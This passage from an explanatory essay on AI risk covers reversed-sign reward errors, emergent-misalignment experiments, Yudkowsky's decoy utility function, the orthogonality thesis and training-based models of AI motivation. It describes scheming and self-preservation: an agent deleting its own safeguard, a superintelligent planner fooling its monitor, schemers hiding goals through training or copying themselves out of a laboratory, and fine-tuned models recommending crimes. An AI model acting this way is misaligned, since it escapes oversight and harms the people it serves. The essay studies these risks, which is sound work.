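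A reversed sign could produce one by accident, though only from certain goals.

| What the agent scores | Best future | Best future with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| paperclips | as many as possible | no paperclips |
| pleasure only | as much pleasure as possible | no pleasure, for example an empty universe |
| suffering, counted as negative | no suffering, for example an empty universe | as much suffering as possible |
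| pleasure minus suffering | as much pleasure as possible | as much suffering as possible |

If an agent's goal counted only pleasure, reversing that goal would at worst make the agent eliminate all pleasure, which it could do by killing everyone. Reversal produces a pain maximiser, or something very close to one, only if the original goal counted suffering as bad, as most people would want a benevolent AI's goal to do.

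The OpenAI bug mentioned earlier is a real example of a reversal, though on a very small scale. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training a language model with 774 million parameters to continue passages of text. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations at a time, and the training rewarded the kind of text they preferred, which in this case was text with positive sentiment.

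The bug reversed both this reward and the penalty for drifting from natural language. If *r* is the reward and *d* the penalty, the training was supposed to maximise *r* − *d*. The bug presumably reversed this whole score to −*r* + *d*, which on its own would favour drifting and lead to gibberish, but it also reversed the penalty a second time. The result would be −*r* − *d*, which favours bad text in good English.

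The researchers had told the labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only once it had finished. OpenAI suggested that labellers should have something like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets workers stop the production line.

The model had no goal of making anyone suffer, and the harm was slight. But the case shows how a reversal can use the designers' judgements. Raters had marked one kind of text as the worst, so the reversed training rewarded exactly that kind.

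### Malicious answers after narrow training

Since 2025, researchers have found that language models can start to express malicious aims without any error in the code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on wrong answers to 6,000 requests in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then asked the model 44 questions, most on other subjects, and counted answers that showed malicious intent to harm or control humans or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

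Training on wrong answers in any of these fields produced such responses, but training on correct answers did not. When a user needed cash quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Researchers call this effect "emergent misalignment" and first saw it after training a model to write insecure code. Models trained on such code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

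Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. They argue that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their initial training text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so training a model on bad advice makes it imitate villains more, even when it answers other questions.

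Other results support this. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports a pattern of activity for "evil" that researchers could add to a model or subtract from it. It also reports that training on wrong answers to maths problems was enough to produce evil responses. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found that such a pattern forms within the first 0.22% of a model's initial training, and that this early version could still push the finished model towards evil answers. The pattern for humour had barely appeared by the end of initial training.

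In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give bad advice in one field and stay harmless elsewhere, but they had to add a penalty to the training to do it. General malice fitted the training data more efficiently and survived disturbances better than malice confined to one field. Experts who made predictions before seeing the results did not foresee this.

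The closest parallel to a reversed sign comes from a study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of sound and harmful answers from a single field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer in each pair labelled as the better one. Before this training, one of the models never preferred the harmful answer in any of eight fields. Afterwards, it preferred the harmful answer in the other seven fields 86% of the time after training on medicine and 97% after training on finance. It lost only about five points on a standard test of reward models, so it hadn't simply broken. A control model trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers still preferred sound advice about 90% of the time.

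However, the reversal was incomplete. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in only 17% of pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training.

None of these systems is a pain maximiser. A model that recommends bank robbery is imitating a criminal, and criminals usually want money. The models also don't consistently describe themselves as malicious. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned AI in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice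 never chose it, though over ten attempts they gave a harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of the test questions respectively.

The malice can also be easy to remove. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it from the model trained on insecure code by training the model further on about 120 examples of secure code. A pain maximiser, like a paperclip maximiser, would resist any such change to its goal.

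### A decoy for a reversed agent

Yudkowsky considered a way to make a reversed sign less dangerous. Let V be a utility function that represents what people value, and let W give an extremely low score to something people don't care about. His example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it. The agent's utility function is U = V + W. If an error reverses the sign of U, the agent fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

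Suppose the agent has 100 units of matter. Each unit scores 1 if it supports people who live well, −1 if it supports people who suffer and −1,000 if it becomes worthless paper. The table shows the total score for each use if all the matter goes to it.

| What the error reverses | Living well | Suffering | Worthless paper | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (V + W) | 100 | −100 | −100,000 | living well |
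| all of U (−V − W) | −100 | 100 | 100,000 | worthless paper |
| V alone (−V + W) | −100 | 100 | −100,000 | suffering |

The last row shows a limit of the method. If the error affects only V, the agent creates as much suffering as it can but still avoids making the paper. This could easily happen if V were a reward model trained on human judgements and W were a separate line of code. Mislabelled training data of the kind Puri and Prakash used would then affect V but not W.

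Yudkowsky rejects the simple version for another reason, which is that the agent would want to delete W. Such a strange event is likely to happen only because the agent's utility function singles it out. Suppose the agent is designing a successor and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the sign of the successor's utility function will flip. If the successor keeps W, a flip leads to 100 units of worthless paper, an expected loss of 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1. Without W, a flip leads to 100 units of suffering, an expected loss of 0.0001. The agent's own scores therefore favour removing the safeguard. People would keep it, because they would not score the paper nearly as low as U does.

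He suggests choosing an event that nobody minds but that would happen at least once anyway. The agent would then have some reason to keep W, since a successor without it would do nothing to prevent such events. The designers would have to set the weight low enough that the agent spent little effort on prevention and did not neglect V. Whether this would be enough to make the agent keep W depends on how likely it thinks a reversal is.

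His preferred solution is to build an early advanced AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids any large effects its operators have not approved. Its designers would not give it a full description of human values, and especially not of what people consider worse than death. People who labelled outcomes for it would use "bad" both for death and for anything worse. Reversing its goal could still lead to everyone's death, but the system would not contain the information needed to pick out a future of torture.

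A comment on the Arbital entry objects that such an AI would not distinguish between extinction and something much worse, even if it had to choose between them, and could not understand why a severely ill person might beg to die. Another comment questions whether an AI could learn what people value without learning what they most want to avoid, because valuing something means preferring it to an alternative. To learn that someone values being free of pain, for example, the AI has to compare that state with being in pain.

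### A small target close to a large one

Yudkowsky thinks that far fewer goals would lead to a fate worse than death than would lead to extinction. Most simple utility functions would lead a powerful agent to rearrange matter in ways that kill people without torturing them. Endless torture requires a goal that singles out a particular kind of very bad future, so a goal drawn at random would hardly ever be to cause pain.

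Developers aim at human welfare rather than choosing goals at random, and a goal that refers to human welfare already contains most of what a pain maximiser needs. Yudkowsky accepts this, which is why he wants designers to keep their systems well away from such goals. The proportion of possible goals that maximise pain determines how likely a completely random goal is to be one of them. If the error is small, such as one wrong sign in a nearly correct design, it matters more how close the intended goal is to one that maximises pain.

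Errors short of a full reversal could also cause great suffering. Sotala and Gloor's third category, "flawed realisation", covers an AI that gets human values mostly right but makes a serious mistake. They give the example of opponents of anaesthesia in Victorian London, who thought preventing improper dreams mattered more than relieving the pain of childbirth. An AI that gave such views too much weight might create more suffering than one with a completely alien goal, though it would not be a pain maximiser.

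The experiments on language models give some further support to the idea that a small change can turn an ordinary goal into a hostile one. A model trained on human writing learns early on to imitate malicious characters, and a little bad training can make it act like them. This makes malicious behaviour more likely to arise by accident than the argument about simple utility functions suggests. The experiments are much weaker evidence that a pain maximiser could arise this way, because even the villains in human writing rarely want as much suffering as possible for everyone, including themselves. The most plausible cause of a pain maximiser still seems to be a reversed sign in a goal that refers to suffering, and the error would have to go unnoticed until the agent was too powerful to stop.

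### Recognising pain without feeling it

To maximise pain, an agent must be able to tell which things suffer and how much. If its goal referred only to outward signs of pain, such as screams, it could fill the galaxy with loudspeakers and hurt nobody. That agent would be a kind of paperclip maximiser, like an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Someone trying to build a pain maximiser could therefore fail in the same way as someone trying to build a benevolent AI.

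Sotala and Gloor describe the requirements for consciousness and suffering as a central unresolved problem. If very simple programs can suffer, a pain maximiser would probably run enormous numbers of them. If suffering requires something more complex, such as a certain kind of self-model, the maximiser would have to build fewer and more elaborate minds. It would have a strong reason to find out which is true, since it could otherwise waste all its resources on things that feel nothing.

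None of this obviously requires the agent to feel pain. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can recognise one and judge how much it hurts from what patients report and how their bodies react. Perhaps nobody can know what pain is like without having felt it, but an agent could rank painful states correctly without that knowledge, provided it had reliable evidence about them. (Whether a full understanding of pain would also give it a motive to stop is a separate question.)

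If comparing pains turned out to require experiencing them, the agent could build a mind that felt them and reported the results. It would have no objection to feeling them itself, because its own pain would count towards the total like anyone else's. It would avoid its own pain only when suffering made it less able to cause pain overall.

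## Can any of these goals be combined with high intelligence?

All three examples assume that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have no goal except maximising paperclips, power or pain. Many people doubt this because they expect a mind much cleverer than their own to notice that paperclips are pointless or that agony is terrible, and to change its goal. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that a more capable AI would also be more moral. If the orthogonality thesis is true, greater intelligence does not guarantee this.

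### The thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom states the thesis in terms of a graph: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Each point on the graph stands for a logically possible agent, and its position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. For example, a genius and a dull machine could both have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

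"Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom about which ends are worth having. The thesis is only about which agents are possible, and Bostrom warns that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The next section covers how likely such goals are to arise. The thesis also doesn't imply that paperclips are as valuable as people. Someone can consistently believe that a paperclip maximiser could exist and that it would be objectively terrible.

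Bostrom says "more or less" any goal because he allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's online draft, *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version that leaves such cases out. It excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who want the agent to be an idiot. It also excludes goals so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material. Armstrong thinks the real claim is that highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal, since anyone can make a clever agent stupider. *AGI Ruin*, a later statement by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, sets a similar limit when it says that intelligence can serve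 "any compact goal".

In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky defines the weak form of the thesis as the claim that if it is feasible to work out how to achieve a goal, some possible agent pursues that goal. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or confused about itself, because pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could exist only with a mental block that stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and the block made it a worse planner. The weak form could still be true, but the strong form would be false.

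Yudkowsky's exceptions include goals that nobody could work out how to achieve, such as making a scrambled numerical summary of the whole universe equal zero. They also include contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and goals that dictate the agent's reasons, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing them. Some designs can hold only certain goals, but this doesn't refute the thesis, which requires only that each goal has at least one suitable design.

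None of the three goals clearly falls under an exception. Making paperclips is easy to plan for, and so is gaining power once the designers have decided how to measure it. Maximising pain is harder to plan for, because nobody knows exactly which things can suffer. But a pain maximiser could act on probabilities, as people who try to reduce animal suffering already do.

### A large space of minds

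Bostrom asks readers to compare the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different, but their brains would look nearly identical under a microscope. All human minds occupy a small region of the space of possible minds, and people's sense of what a mind must want comes from that region. Yudkowsky notes that if a description of a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions. The claim that at least one possible mind has some property therefore has an enormous number of chances to be true.

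This argument doesn't prove much. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, compares it to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are infinitely many whole numbers, when in fact none does. He also points out that the argument equally supports the possibility of a highly intelligent agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, though defenders of the thesis usually exclude such agents. Yudkowsky accepts that the argument is crude, and values it mainly for casting doubt on the assumption that an AI will want what people want.

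### Facts and preferences

The philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality often slide from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be. "It is sunny" doesn't imply "I ought to go outside" unless we add something like "it is good for me to get some sun". Hume also thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. If he was right, a paperclip maximiser could learn every fact there is and still have no motive to do anything except make paperclips.

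Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory of motivation, but Yudkowsky needs only a weaker point. We can find out whether it is sunny without first deciding whether it would be better to be outside. Similarly, the number of paperclips a plan would produce is a matter of fact, and someone who thinks paperclips worthless can estimate it as well as someone who loves them. (Whether a paperclip maximiser deals with any questions other than factual ones comes up later.)

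An agent also has to decide which facts are worth knowing, and this seems to require preferences. A paperclip maximiser with no curiosity might study only paperclips and fall behind more inquisitive minds. But if we can see that electromagnetism would be useful for making paperclips, an intelligent agent would see that too and have a reason to study it. Instrumental convergence therefore gives orthogonality some support. If curiosity is useful for almost any goal, an agent doesn't need it as a final goal to do good science.

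Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also have a design so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

### Paperclips for money

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty planning how to make a great many. They would build factories, study metallurgy and keep harvesting food. If people could make these plans for money, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make the same plans without being paid.

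The same reasoning applies to pain, and the example doesn't need aliens. An anaesthetist has to predict how much each procedure will hurt in order to choose the least painful one, and a pain maximiser could use the same predictions to choose the most painful. Politicians and generals have planned how to gain power throughout history, often very intelligently.

Geraschenko objects that this shows only how hard a goal is to achieve, not how hard it is to have. People who made paperclips for the aliens would want the money for something else, and would never have to value paperclips for their own sake. Perhaps no sufficiently intelligent mind could value them that way.

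One of Armstrong's suggestions may help to close this gap. A gunman can force someone to work on almost any task without making the victim less intelligent. Designers could build both roles into one machine, with an intelligent planner that wants above all to survive and a simple monitor that erases it if paperclip production falls. The machine as a whole would pursue paperclips intelligently, even though the planner's main goal was to survive. This seems plausible for a planner of roughly human intelligence. A superintelligent planner would probably find it easier to fool the monitor than to keep making paperclips, so the suggestion is weakest for superintelligence, the case where the thesis is most controversial.

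### Gandhi's pill

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. If he knows what it does, he will refuse it. He would be glad to kill after taking it, but he decides based on what he wants now, which is for people not to die.

For the same reason, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to start loving humanity, just as it would refuse to start wanting staples. A goal is reflectively stable if an agent that could rewrite itself would choose to keep it. By this reasoning, the power and pain maximisers' goals are normally stable too. A power maximiser that came to love music might give up some of its control in exchange for an orchestra, and a pain maximiser that came to pity its victims would let them go.

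Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes an exception. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and gives it an ultimatum. If the maximiser refuses to adopt the same goal, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. If the maximiser agrees, its captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, which would be the size of Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser agrees, and from then on it wants to preserve ecosystems. But it changed its goal for the sake of paperclips, not because it realised that ecosystems matter more.

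The argument from Gandhi's pill shows that an agent that already has a goal, and judges every change by it, would try to keep that goal. As Geraschenko points out, it doesn't show that the agent could become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent with circular preferences might want to keep them too, but anyone could drain its resources by charging it a small fee for each trade around the circle.

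### Designs with a free choice of goal

One can defend the thesis more directly by describing a highly intelligent agent whose designers can choose its goal freely. The expected-utility maximiser seems to be such an agent, since its designers can replace its utility function without changing the rest of its design. But no real machine has nearly enough computing power to work out the expected utility of every possible action.

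AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, has the same difficulty, since no computer could run it. A comment on *General purpose intelligence* points out that AIXI can maximise only some function of its own sense data, such as a reward signal. This corrects Armstrong's draft, which says that AIXI and its computable variants work with any utility function. A version designed to see paperclips would achieve its goal by watching a convincing film of them, so AIXI as it stands could not be any of the three agents.

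Other researchers have worked on designs for agents that can reason about and rewrite themselves while keeping their preferences. According to Arbital, all these designs leave the choice of utility function open. As of early 2017, the computing time for the most advanced of them grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. If the number of steps were 2^(2^n), a statement of size 2 would take 16 steps, and one of size 9 would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who thinks all AIs will end up valuing life must believe that researchers could make such designs efficient for protecting life but not for making paperclips.

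Armstrong tries to get from ideal agents to real ones with a thought experiment. An agent with unlimited resources and some goal G sets out to design the best real-world agent for achieving G. If it succeeds, an efficient agent with goal G is physically possible. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that the designer would fail, that a human society would fail even with a million years to try, and that no training or evolution could ever produce such an agent. These consequences make the denial look implausible, but they aren't independent evidence against it because, as Armstrong acknowledges, they all follow from the single claim that no efficient agent with goal G can exist.

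Armstrong also uses the example of an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. A person with almost any goal, whether a doctor or a torturer, could ask it about many possible actions and then take the one that would best achieve that goal. The person and the oracle would together form a highly intelligent system with the person's goal. To reject this argument, a critic would have to claim that a machine can be superb at prediction only while it serves certain goals.

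Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as it can. The same methods work for a wide range of reward functions, even badly chosen ones, and some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game. As Turner warned, the reward in training may not be the goal of the finished system. Dung also leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

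### Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

Critics may object that these arguments, if good, would also show that a superintelligence could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky accepts that this objection applies to some of them. For example, the space of possible minds presumably contains some that believe 2 + 2 = 5. A crude version of Hume's argument has the same fault. Whatever makes a mind prefer curing cancer to making paperclips could have been built differently, but so could whatever makes it answer "4".

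The other arguments don't apply so easily to goals. An engineer who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 will order the wrong number of bolts, but wanting to build a pointless bridge doesn't prevent an engineer from building it well. Reflection also affects beliefs and goals differently. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green has reason to look through a camera and change its mind if the sky turns out to be blue. A paperclip maximiser has no similar reason to make its desire for paperclips depend on what a camera shows, because it wouldn't expect this to lead to more paperclips.

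This reply works if goals can't be true or false the way beliefs can. Some philosophers think there are truths about which goals are worth having, and they would compare wanting only paperclips to a mistake in arithmetic.

Geraschenko objects more generally that people defend a trivial version of the thesis and then rely on a more useful but implausible one. If "any goal" means any goal that a powerful mind can have, the thesis is trivially true. If it means any goal that we can't yet rule out, he thinks the thesis is probably false, because undiscovered theorems may rule out more goals. This is a fair warning against complete confidence, but he doesn't suggest a theorem that would rule out maximising paperclips, power or pain.

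### Two senses of "intelligence"

The usual argument that AI threatens human survival has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that both premises are true on a charitable reading, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, while in the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If they are right, the argument is invalid.

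Müller and Cannon also argue that neither meaning of "intelligence" works in both premises. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone whose parents had raised him to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of his life, so a mind with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. But a purely instrumental intelligence may not be dangerous. A chess program evaluates only what is on the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise that people could switch it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that could think this broadly about its situation would not also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

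Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go player. People who worry about AI suppose that it could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but seem to suppose that it couldn't think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that stabbing people hurts them and should therefore be avoided. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first thought but not the others.

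Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider all these thoughts but would not accept all of them. It needs a standard to judge whether another goal would be better than its own, and its present goal is that standard. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, killing everyone does not have negative utility unless it reduces the number of wins. Häggström thinks a more intelligent mind may reject moral claims of this kind for the same reason that it is less likely to believe the moon is made of green cheese. He concludes that all intelligence is instrumental. In his view, people revise their goals partly because they don't clearly know what their goals are.

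Dung answers that the thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from skill in moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and still not care about doing what they recommend. He suggests that humans may be no exception, because their real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This seems doubtful, since hunger strikers override the drive for food. His other suggestion, that humans and AI systems may differ, is safer.

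Any good planner could discover that stabbing hurts, but concluding that it should therefore be avoided is a further step. A pain maximiser would know very well that stabbing hurts and treat that as a reason to stab, so a wide view of the situation isn't enough to lead an agent to avoid stabbing.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been, all along, to maximise paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a clever agent can have a fixed goal such as maximising paperclips, which is the point in dispute.

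### If morality is objective

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them, whether or not the designers want this. The paper also points out that we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. A machine might therefore know moral laws and still break them.

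Häggström thinks morality would change a paperclip maximiser's goal only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. He is sceptical of this combination, but he accepts that it would defeat most of his argument.

The view that moral judgements necessarily motivate is a form of moral internalism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

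Even the strongest internalism may not rule out a dangerous machine. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and have no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that the professor is only using moral words, without sincerely judging that anything is wrong. Dung applies this to a machine that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. On this view, the machine kills everyone without having made a genuine moral judgement.

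Objective morality might not be good for people either. If the correct morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence that followed it might replace people with something that feels more pleasure, as a pleasure maximiser would.

### Understanding pain

The argument from objective morality looks most convincing for pain. People can learn that pain is bad by touching a hot stove, without any moral theory. Its badness seems to be part of what it feels like. If so, anyone who fully understood agony would see it as something to stop. A pain maximiser has to understand agony very well, while a paperclip maximiser could more easily remain ignorant of it.

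Much depends on what "fully understood" means. If an agent can predict and rank pains without knowing what they feel like, it could lack the knowledge that motivates and still plan just as well. If it can't, it would have to feel pain itself, and it might then want the feeling to stop. But wanting one's own pain to stop is different from wanting nobody to suffer. Human torturers, for example, have felt pain, and this probably helps them know what will hurt others.

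A critic could answer that the difference between one's own pain and other people's is arbitrary, and that a perfect reasoner would ignore it. A comment on Armstrong's draft similarly suggests that an AI may need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability may include a dislike of arbitrary goals. The ultimate philosopher might then decide that every goal except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary. Another commenter replies that an agent would have no reason to give up a goal for being arbitrary, because giving it up wouldn't help achieve it.

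The argument succeeds only if understanding pain makes an agent care about everyone's pain, and if this concern outweighs whatever else the agent wants. Human experience gives little support for either step. It does suggest that a mind that felt agony and wasn't bothered by it at all would be very unlike ours, and perhaps we can't be sure that such a mind is possible. This doubt wouldn't apply to a pain maximiser that never felt pain.

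### Indifference to Tuesdays

The English philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is all "intelligence" means in the thesis.

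When Tuesday comes, Parfit's man does care about his pain, so he will try to cancel the operation he booked on Monday. The philosopher Sharon Street discusses a version whose preferences stay the same all week. On Tuesdays he becomes detached from his pain, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, and Street doesn't find him obviously irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that he isn't really suffering on Tuesdays, and proposes a test. He must choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, when a machine will make him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as ever.

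Even if the man who chooses to have his pain on Tuesday is irrational, he can still read a calendar, compare pains correctly and arrange the week he prefers. A pain maximiser might be irrational in the same sense and still outwit everyone who tried to stop it. Some philosophers define intelligence to include having reasonable ends, and by their definition a paperclip maximiser isn't intelligent. Yudkowsky replies that if a machine can surround a star with solar collectors, refusing to call it intelligent doesn't change what it can do.

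### Goals that make an agent less efficient

Even if a highly intelligent agent could have any of these goals, some might put it at a disadvantage. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect evolved minds to care about surviving and flourishing, but a weaker reason to expect the same of minds that people design. Even if designed minds did care about their own survival, that concern would be closer to wanting power than to benevolence.

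The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning about the world and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, removing an AI's moral sensitivity might damage its other abilities. Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligence must be moral, so his view is compatible with the weak form of the thesis, but it is hard to reconcile with the strong form.

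Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different doubt in comments on Arbital's entry. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high if the thesis means that an agent with any goal could be almost perfectly efficient. He suggested that systems that only want to expand their own influence might have a basic advantage. An agent with any other goal might have to keep working to stop parts of itself from spreading for their own sake. He also suggested that a complicated goal might require more storage and communication than a simple one, because it has to shape decisions throughout the system.

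Small losses of efficiency might not matter much. Christiano imagines two projects racing to take over the world. Their productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of about two. A project that is 5% less productive on average would still win about 48% of the time. On the same assumptions, one that is half as productive would win about 24% of the time.

Christiano thought his doubts applied more to human values than to paperclips, because human values are more complicated, so the doubts don't favour benevolent agents. If he is right, the power maximiser would be the least affected. The pain maximiser might be at the greatest disadvantage of the three, because its goal requires it to work out which things suffer and how much.

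### What the thesis leaves open

Tarsney concludes from orthogonality only that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power. High intelligence in any of the three agents would therefore give us no good reason to expect that agent to be harmless, and a better understanding of suffering might only make the pain maximiser more effective. Orthogonality also implies that a benevolent superintelligence is possible, which contradicts the idea that every intelligent machine must turn against people.

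It doesn't follow that any of these agents has intentions or values. Bostrom writes of "motivation", but he allows for a superintelligence with nothing like beliefs or desires, which he suggests calling an "optimization process". Armstrong's test for having a goal is similarly undemanding. If a system reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, he counts those outcomes as its goals, so a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has ice cream as a goal. By that test, a thermostat might also have a goal, since it brings a room to the same temperature whether the room starts cold or warm.

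## Would such goals arise and last in practice?

The orthogonality thesis could be true even if no realistic process would ever produce a paperclip maximiser. Design or training would first have to produce an agent with a strange goal, and the agent would then have to keep that goal while it learns, rewrites itself and deals with rivals. Some critics of the paperclip story think that few goals would survive all this, and that wanting power is the main exception.

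The thesis doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, so evidence that competition favours some of them doesn't refute it. But a prediction of disaster also requires that the systems people actually build become extremely capable while keeping goals that humans find worthless.

### What training favours

Turner pointed out that training strengthens whatever internal patterns led to rewarded behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) uses this to predict what motivations a finished system will have. In this model, a pattern counts as a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to a particular result. The model's predictions depend on whether pursuing that result would help the pattern survive training and influence the released system.

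Suppose developers reward a coding assistant for passing tests and then release it. A pattern that aimed at paperclips in the distant future would do well, because it could make paperclips only if it survived until release, so it would have a reason to pass the tests. A pattern that aimed at reward, or at its own influence, would pass them too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three families of motivation that fit training equally well:

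- "fitness-seekers" want influence after release, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward
- "schemers" want something that this influence would bring about, such as paperclips
- "kludges" are mixtures of narrower motives that together produce the same behaviour

A power maximiser would be much like a fitness-seeker that wants influence, while paperclip and pain maximisers would be schemers. They would be hard to tell apart in training, since all three would behave well until release. But a schemer might also be tempted to copy itself out of the laboratory, or to accept a deal from its developers, if that promised more paperclips or pain than staying in favour. If it did either in a test designed to catch it, further training might remove its goal.

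There are vastly more long-term goals than ways of wanting influence, which is a reason to expect schemers, though any particular goal, such as maximising pain, accounts for only a tiny share of them. However, a system that wants influence directly doesn't have to remember what the influence is for. A schemer that only had to earn reward in training might even lose the rest of its motivation through disuse, much as Mill's miser forgets what money buys.

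That schemer would end up wanting reward rather than power, however. Developers could offer a system a high reward for openly harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker would take the offer, even if it knew that its developers would retrain it afterwards. An agent that wanted influence would refuse, to keep its goals hidden.

Christiano made an earlier argument of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). He compares influence-seeking AI with organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. He argues that once influence-seeking behaviour appears in a large system, it tends to spread unless something suppresses it. Training searches through a huge number of possible policies, and one that sought influence would score well because performing well is a way to gain influence.

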